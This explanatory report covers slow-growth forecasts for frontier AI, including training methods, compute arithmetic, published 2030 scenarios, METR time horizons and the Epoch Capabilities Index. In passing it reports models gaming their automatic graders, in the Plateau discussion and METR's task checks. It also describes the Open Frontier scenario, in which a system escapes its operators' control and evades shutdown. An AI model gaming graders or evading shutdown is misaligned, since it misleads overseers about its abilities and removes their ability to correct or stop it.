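# Slow-growth scenarios for frontier AI: training cost, technical ceilings and data limits

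## How frontier models are trained and what makes them improve

Slow-growth scenarios for frontier AI are forecasts in which the most capable AI models improve by only ten to twenty percent a year. The common reasoning is that developers will run short of money for training, methods that still bring gains, or training data.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a trip. Each is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Every connection has a number, called a parameter, that sets its strength. These parameters are set by training, not by hand, and most of the questions in a slow-growth forecast are about what happens during training.

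### From raw text to a released model

The leading companies keep most details of their training secret, so the clearest view comes from developers that publish theirs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole process for Beam, the first downloadable model from the company Reflection, introduced in November 2026. Beam is probably somewhat behind the frontier, since Reflection mostly compares it with other downloadable models. But it went through the same stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

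Developers start by preparing the training data. Reflection's engineers gathered web pages, computer code and scientific documents, filtered them for quality and removed duplicates. They also removed material that overlapped with test questions, because a model trained on the answers scores higher than its ability warrants. Some developers also create synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write or rewrite. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, includes about 10 trillion tokens of it.

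Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Common words are often one token each, and rare words are often split into several. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 different tokens, and its pretraining data totaled 23.8 trillion tokens.

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. At every position in the text, it assigns a probability to each of the 152,000 candidate tokens. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Over trillions of these corrections, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the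 other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this simple process produces.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of 152,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 152,000, or about 11.9. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

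A loss figure means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own program code, and code is more predictable than most prose. Loss per token also depends on the model's vocabulary. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to guess, which lowers the loss per token for a reason unrelated to ability.

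The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into a model. For pretraining there is a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Of the six operations per parameter and token, two are used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them at a time. It is a "mixture of experts": its layers contain 256 alternative blocks, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that the active parameters largely determine the compute in such models. Beam's training compute therefore comes to roughly 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest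 model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs anywhere have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 30 times Beam's total and 10 times the DeepSeek model's.

After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam in a shorter stage it calls midtraining. This stage used material with checkable answers and increased the amount of text Beam can process at once to a million tokens.

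The resulting model can continue a text very well but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on worked examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A task might be to fix a software bug, with automatic tests to check whether the fix works. DeepSeek uses a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt earns a reward based on how far it beats the group's average. Reflection ran RL for four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which is some seven million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. Beam made over 100 million attempts during those weeks, and it kept improving on Reflection's own tests as the company added RL compute. DeepSeek and Reflection both trained separate specialist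 models at this stage and then taught a single model to imitate them all, which is called distillation.

RL can change a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL. A ceiling on AI inferred from pretraining alone therefore leaves out a large part of the recent gains. Progress also sped up at roughly the time leading developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, dates a 90% acceleration in the group's index of model capability to April 2024.

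Before release, developers test the model for safety and add software such as a chat window, filters for harmful requests, and tools for searching the web or running code. After training, every answer requires further computation, called inference compute. Generating one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, or about 47 billion FLOP for Beam, so a 200-token reply takes around 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which users may never see, the same reply takes about a hundred times as much compute.

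Letting a model think for longer is often worth the extra computation, and it can substitute for some training, but not all of it. DeepSeek sells a smaller version of its largest model, with 13 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and found that it gets comparable results on reasoning problems when given more time to think. The smaller model still knows fewer facts and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks.

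### The inputs and how they multiply

Bengio and colleagues name compute, data and algorithms as the three drivers of progress at the frontier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits the same three for AI's long-run improvement. A developer's training compute is the money it spends on chips times the FLOP each dollar buys. It helps to separate these factors when considering slow growth, because spending depends on investors and revenue, while FLOP per dollar depends on chip makers.

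Algorithms are the methods of training: the design of the network, the way parameters get their corrections, the choice and order of the data. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which is to say that they lower the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The mixture of experts is an example. One can then speak of "effective compute", the amount that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods:

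effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first row below assumes that spending on a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold in a year, the rate since 2020 that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's cost modelling. It also assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP as the year before, so training compute grows 4.9-fold. The 1.4 was chosen to bring this close to the fivefold annual growth that Bengio and colleagues give. The last assumption is that algorithms become three times as efficient, within the published range of two- to sixfold. The other rows change one or more of these factors.

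| Case | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | ×3.5 | ×1.4 | ×3 | ×14.7 |
| Spending stops growing | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×3 | ×4.2 |
| Spending grows half as much, algorithms improve twice as much | ×1.75 | ×1.4 | ×6 | ×14.7 |
| All three grow by a tenth | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | ×1.1 | ×1.3 |

The table gives multiples of effective compute. A model with fifteen times the effective compute isn't fifteen times as capable; each tenfold increase tends to bring a further, fairly predictable step in capability. The table also shows why a forecast of one input is a poor guide to overall growth. Even if training budgets stopped growing now, effective compute would still more than quadruple within a year, provided that chips and algorithms kept improving as before.

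Data is not listed as a separate factor because it is counted as part of compute. Under the rule of thumb above, compute is divided between parameters and tokens. If good tokens ran out, a developer could still build a larger model or repeat the same text in training, but past some point each FLOP would bring less improvement. According to Bengio and colleagues, training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so demand for data is rising fast.

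Offsetting of this kind already happens. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but still beats it on a range of benchmarks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of them still advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to algorithms.

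However, these inputs depend on one another, because better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds progress up by a factor of about 1.46. Doubling the speed requires twice as much of both inputs, or about 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays fixed. The exponents are assumed, and other values would be defensible, but it is hard to dispute that fixed compute limits the gain from extra labour. Research and development also accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending, so a company short of money would also improve its algorithms more slowly.

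Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes another link. Many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs had stayed small, nobody would have seen most of that gain. So if compute stops growing, some of the algorithmic progress in the table might stop too, and the second row would be too optimistic.

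A forecaster who expects growth of ten to twenty percent a year has to account for every input. If the forecast relies on budgets leveling off, or on the limited supply of text on the web, the forecaster also has to explain why the other inputs will not make up the difference, or why the shortage will limit them too.

### Three arguments for a slowdown

Forecasters of slow growth rely on three main arguments. The first is that the cost of a frontier training run multiplies each year, and at some point companies will be unable or unwilling to pay. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that, if the trend continues, the necessary clusters of chips will cost more than $100 billion by 2030. The second argument is that present methods may be approaching technical ceilings, so that larger models and longer RL bring ever smaller gains and some abilities stay out of reach no matter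 how much compute is used. The third is that people have written only a finite amount of good text, which training sets growing 2.5-fold a year would soon exhaust.

Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose, through pauses, regulation or agreed ceilings. Pachocki proposed "common limits" of this kind in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) considered them on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers under such an agreement hold back, whereas in a slow-growth scenario models improve by only ten to twenty percent a year even though developers push as hard as they can.

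## Published scenarios of slow AI progress

Several organisations have published scenarios in which AI progress slows or stops before 2030. The main ones describe what AI will be able to do by then but give no annual percentage, so ten to twenty percent a year is a rate to test against them. They also show how people who study the question think a slowdown might happen, and some are old enough to compare with what has happened since.

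### Where the scenarios come from

Two of the most recent slow-progress scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", appear in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British government. Its team wrote a first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. The team discarded the combinations that made no sense, and the experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose five. For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science added a sixth uncertainty, the loss of jobs to AI, and rewrote all the scenarios with newer evidence.

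Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists and extended measured trends to mid-2030, using information up to October 2025. Their four scenarios are "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". Bengio and colleagues adopted all four in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

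"Plateau" comes from *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The centre also built its scenarios by combining uncertainties. It consulted experts using a process loosely based on the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 experts from universities, industry and policy answer forecasting questions about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked the panel to divide 100 percent among them.

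### What slows progress, and what AI can still do

| Scenario | Written by | What slows progress | What AI can do at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | GO-Science | After 2028: too little compute, limits of current model designs, too little good data on specialised work | Writes nearly all code and beats experts at software and cybersecurity; weak at open-ended work and new ideas |
| Open Frontier | GO-Science | After 2028: international conflict disrupts the supply of compute | Much the same as Slow Burn, but freely downloadable models come close to the best |
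| Progress Stalls | Hobbs and colleagues | Soon after 2025: larger models and more reasoning training stop paying off, or money and inputs run short | About what it could do in 2025: short, clearly specified tasks with a lot of human help |
| Progress Slows | Hobbs and colleagues | After 2025: the easy improvements run out and investors see lower returns | Clearly specified computer tasks that take a person hours or days |
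| Plateau | Centre for Future Generations | By 2026: a "data wall", models that game their graders, stalled US investment | Useful but narrow work |
| LEAP "slow" | Murphy and colleagues | Left open | Assists people capably without replacing them |

Progress in the two GO-Science scenarios is slow only compared with recent years. GO-Science rates AI capability in both at 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, but a rating of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In Open Frontier, AI can still run cyberattacks that last for weeks, and a system occasionally escapes its operators' control and evades shutdown. The harm in Slow Burn is mostly economic. Markets fall in 2028, many start-ups collapse, and the surviving developers put more effort into turning existing models into products than into building better ones.

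Hobbs and colleagues compare their Progress Stalls scenario to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose greatly between 1930 and 1960, then leveled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. They compare Progress Slows to the discovery of antibiotics. Researchers found many between the 1940s and the 1960s, and fewer once the existing methods had turned up the easy ones. The OECD team also gives a good reason to doubt a complete stall. Researchers will probably find some better algorithms by 2030, and larger training runs are likely to bring some improvement even if they disappoint their developers.

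Most of these scenarios combine several causes, which is sensible because developers can often offset a single shortage. But none comes with an estimate of how much each cause contributes, so they are little help in judging whether, say, a lack of data would be enough by itself. Some of the causes aren't technical or economic limits, so they don't support the view that large models are close to a technical ceiling. Open Frontier depends on conflict in East Asia, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for public caution or government policy as routes to a slowdown.

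### The OECD scenarios as growth rates

The OECD paper comes closest to giving a rate of progress. It uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues start from a time horizon of 137 minutes in 2025 that doubles every seven months.

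In Progress Stalls, the time horizon doubles once more and stays there, at about four and a half hours. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before: 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

months = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3

By mid-2030 this brings the time horizon to about two days. In the paper, a month is 43,830 minutes, so a day is 24 hours and a two-day task is 48 hours of skilled work, more than a normal working week.

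If the time horizon grew 10% a year from 137 minutes in mid-2025, it would reach about 3.7 hours by mid-2030. At 20% a year, it would reach about 5.7 hours. The Progress Stalls figure lies between the two. In Progress Slows, the time horizon is still growing by roughly half each year in 2030. So on this measure, forecasting growth of 10% to 20% a year means forecasting that AI progress practically stalls. Other measures of capability may lead to a different conclusion.

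### How likely experts think slow progress is

GO-Science deliberately assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues thought the uncertainty too great to assign any. The OECD team consulted specialists, whose expectations for AI in 2030 fell mostly within the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. Some also found a stall plausible.

In the best-known estimate, from the summer of 2025, the average expert on the LEAP panel gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues present the 28% as the chance that AI will level off close to its 2025 abilities.

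The first of two problems with reading it that way is the wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this soon after the results came out. The experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Suppose one expert is sure that 28% of the panel will choose "slow", and another thinks there is a 28% chance that everybody will. Both answer 28, but the first is certain that "slow" will not be the panel's leading choice.

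The other problem is that "slow" covers a wide range of outcomes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the slow scenario in its own survey, which used the same three levels. In that scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. It tops up an online grocery order, and in some homes a robot unloads the dishwasher. Each ability counts only if AI does the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. This is much more than AI could do in 2025. An expert who expected all of it would pick "slow", and so would an expert who expected no progress at all, because there was no slower option.

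Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each scenario more directly. The average economist in their survey gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress and 38.6% to slow progress. It isn't obvious why the 38.6% is higher than the LEAP figure. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between economists and other experts on their panel, so the respondents' profession probably doesn't fully explain the gap. In these surveys, a sizable minority of expert opinion was on the side of slow progress, broadly defined.

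Since then, AI has tended to progress faster than such groups expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) had underestimated AI progress on three well-known benchmarks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a more recent survey, opened on April 20, 2026, in which the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

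The experts in that survey were asked again about AI's effect on society by 2040, and they also expected a somewhat larger effect than they had in 2025. All this suggests that 28% is too high for the end of 2026, but it is hard to know by how much because the original question has not been repeated.

### How the scenarios have held up

Progress Stalls has fared worst, at least for software. Its time horizon for 2030 was about four and a half hours. According to GO-Science, METR had already measured around 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD released its scenarios. The prediction would still have been too low with a higher starting point. Elsewhere in their paper, Hobbs and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 217 minutes instead of 137, but doubling 217 minutes gives only 7.2 hours.

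The 12-hour figure from February was ahead of every OECD path except possibly the accelerating one. Even starting from the 217 minutes of August 2025, a steady doubling every seven months, as in Progress Continues, would not have reached 12 hours until about August 2026. By November 2026, METR's figure for the best public models had reached 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, more than half of the 48 hours that Progress Slows allows for mid-2030.

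These numbers are weak evidence about work that is harder to specify and check. GO-Science warns that METR's measure covers structured tasks at partial reliability and does not imply the same independence in messier jobs. Much of the OECD's description of slow progress concerns other abilities, such as learning new skills on the job, dealing with several people at once or handling objects in a cluttered room. On the OECD's nine scales of ability, where 5 is human level, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence were both at 2 in late 2024, and they barely rise even in the Progress Slows scenario. Programming could advance rapidly while robotics nearly stalls, and Hobbs and colleagues include a few uneven variants of this kind.

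The Centre for Future Generations tied Plateau to particular years, which makes it easier to check. It imagined that US investment would stall and that a lack of data would hold models back by 2026. Investment grew instead. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five US companies with the highest capital spending would invest $736 billion over 2025 and 2026. Models also kept improving, so if there is a data wall, developers had not hit it by the end of 2026. The Centre was right that models would learn to game their automatic graders, but this has not stopped them from getting better at the tasks.

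Slow Burn and Open Frontier cannot yet fail in the same way, because progress in them continues until 2028, but their descriptions of 2030 can already be compared with the present. GO-Science pictures AI writing nearly all code by 2030, and models already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. It also expects AI in 2030 to be limited at producing novel insights, which is hard to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics that a foundation published in 2000. The LEAP experts had given AI a 60% chance of solving one of them, or helping substantially, by 2040. Other parts of Slow Burn still describe the present fairly well. For example, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and still needs a person to step in from time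 to time.

### Scenarios as tests of policy

This kind of scorekeeping treats the scenarios as predictions, which they were not meant to be. GO-Science calls its scenarios tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policies. A department can test a plan for retraining workers, for example, against each of the five futures. GO-Science left out any action by the British government because users are supposed to try out those actions themselves. It had already written in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presented the earlier set, that scenarios are not predictions. Hobbs and colleagues describe theirs as plausible futures for informing policy.

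*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defends planning for a scenario without first agreeing on how likely it is. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan in this way. They need only judge that it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would require preparation. By that standard, a decade of slow AI progress deserves some planning even if it is unlikely, because governments and companies are spending heavily on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

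The reply is reasonable, but it restricts how people can use the scenarios in an argument. If Slow Burn is not a prediction, its appearance in a government document is no evidence that AI will slow after 2028, and anyone arguing that it will has to draw evidence from the limits themselves.

A scenario must also remain possible to be a useful test. An agency that checked its cybersecurity plans against Progress Stalls would be preparing for AI that can handle four-hour software tasks in 2030, which is easier to defend against than the AI of 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures, and an outdated slow scenario is an especially comfortable one. GO-Science's versions are safer because their slowdown starts after 2028. AI progresses rapidly for two more years first, so a government that planned for these scenarios would still be preparing for AI well beyond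 today's systems.

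## What ten to twenty percent a year means, and the measured pace

A forecast that AI will improve by ten to twenty percent a year is incomplete until the forecaster names the quantity that grows. It could be the length of the tasks models can finish, their scores on a test or an index, or the revenue they generate. The same year of progress can be a tenfold rise on one measure and an 8 percent rise on another.

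For any quantity that grows by a constant percentage,

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

At 10 percent a year a quantity doubles in about 7.3 years, at 15 percent in 5.0 and at 20 percent in 3.8. Over four years, these rates add 46, 75 and 107 percent.

### How METR measures time horizons

Percentage growth is easier to interpret for METR's time horizon than for most measures of AI. The time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, so it is at least clear what doubling it means.

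METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work through tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. A model then tries each task six times, with tools for running code, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the automatic grader. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

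chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually works several times faster. The model succeeds at about half of these tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third. The people who set the times had never seen the project before, so two hours means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people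 could share them out.

### The pace of the time horizon

METR has changed its task set twice in 2026. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks, on which the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
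|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 task set | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 task set | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| For comparison: 20 percent a year | 3.8 years | 1.2-fold |

At 15 percent growth a year, the 27 hours would become about 47 hours after four years. At the pace in the November update, models would reach 47 hours in less than three months. For growth to slow to 20 percent a year, the doubling time would have to be about 13 times as long as it is now, and for 10 percent, about 24 times as long.

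The individual horizons are much less certain than the table may suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that in February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end of that interval is no higher than METR's central estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was uncertain because few tasks were long enough for the new model to fail at them. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours on that task set was unreliable, so it needed harder tasks. In January, one of the method's main authors complained in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

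Growth rates are more reliable, because an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The analysis did not test whether METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend.

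The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent. That is a large revision, but if the true growth were 20 percent a year, METR's overstatement of the horizon would have to grow about eightfold each year, and none of these problems is nearly that large. A cruder comparison also suggests growth well above 20 percent. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and the best public models reached 27 hours a year later. This fivefold rise is half of what the trend implies, and the newer figure comes from a harder set of tasks.

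All this concerns well-specified work that a computer can grade. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

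The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on such hard-to-score tasks, but the rate is much harder to estimate because the tasks have no agreed score.

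### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground, and it looks much calmer. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score per model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is large if the benchmark separates models within a narrow range of ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. If α_b is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, a model one unit below scores 27 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent. Epoch AI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores of many models on many benchmarks. It can compare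 two models that were tested on different benchmarks if enough other models were tested on both.

The fit determines only differences, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. It lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, and these are apparently the scale's two fixed points. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an earlier convention.

This makes percentages on the ECI nearly meaningless, as they are for everyday temperatures. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise of 100 percent, but the same warming in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is a rise of 36 percent. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and soon afterwards found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Another 14 points would be a rise of 8 percent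 from 174, but 19 percent if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score.

The best model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, so the record rose by about 13 percent in a year. Epoch AI refits the scores as new results arrive, and they can shift by a couple of points, but on this scale frontier AI really did improve by ten to twenty percent. Nobody would call it a slow year. Setting ECI scores beside METR's January estimates shows how much ability a few points can represent:

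| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 5.3 hours |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points, or 19 percent, and the time horizon grew about sixtyfold, or almost six doublings. That is roughly four points per doubling, though the conversion is imprecise because Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133. At that rate, 14 points a year would be about three and a half doublings a year, close to the pace METR reported in November.

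So the two charts agree, although one shows a nearly straight line and the other a steep, accelerating curve. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same chart with different vertical scales, and that neither scale is the true one. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, which is hard to believe. But the even steps of the ECI come from the choice of σ. With that function, going from 27 to 50 percent on a test represents as much new ability as going from 73 to 88 percent, and the index assumes this for every benchmark. Other functions would fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

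The same difficulty affects claims that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, six months after the acceleration in the ECI. Lewis suspects that both accelerations could partly reflect the tests, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, a slowdown could look like steady progress, and wider ranges would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI adds that the speed-up appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and RL works best. It did not appear on WeirdML, which tests models without external tools, although there was little earlier data for comparison.

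More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined it together with internal information, most of which the company redacted. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the earlier pace. METR was more guarded and warned that models tuned to the benchmarks could have inflated the figure, though even 1.1 would mean that progress had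 not slowed.

### Test scores near the ceiling

Slow growth on a single benchmark is sometimes guaranteed, because scores can't exceed 100 percent. A model that scores 90 percent can improve its score by at most about 11 percent. Progress on any one test will therefore eventually flatten, even if models keep improving.

Error rates give a different impression. Suppose a model halves its errors each year, and suppose a job needs 20 correct steps in a row, with no chance to go back and fix a mistake:

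| Year | Score | Rise in score | Error rate | Chance of 20 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 12.5% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 5.6% | 5% | 36% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 60% |

The score rises by less each year, while the model goes from useless to fairly dependable at the longer job. Agents (models that carry out many actions in sequence) do this kind of job, though they can often notice and fix their errors.

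Error rates are not the correct scale either. Lewis points out that for an autopilot the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, while an AI that made scientific breakthroughs on a small share of its attempts would already be transformative. Some of the remaining "errors" on an old benchmark may also be mistakes in the answer key, which no model can remove. A score near 100 percent mostly shows that people need a harder test, so slow gains at that level reflect the limit of the test and are not evidence of a technical ceiling for AI.

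### Ordinary work and economic measures

The most serious challenge to the fast numbers comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. The central estimates for real tasks were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolation was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam matched the estimates to the specific models the two companies had measured, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold.

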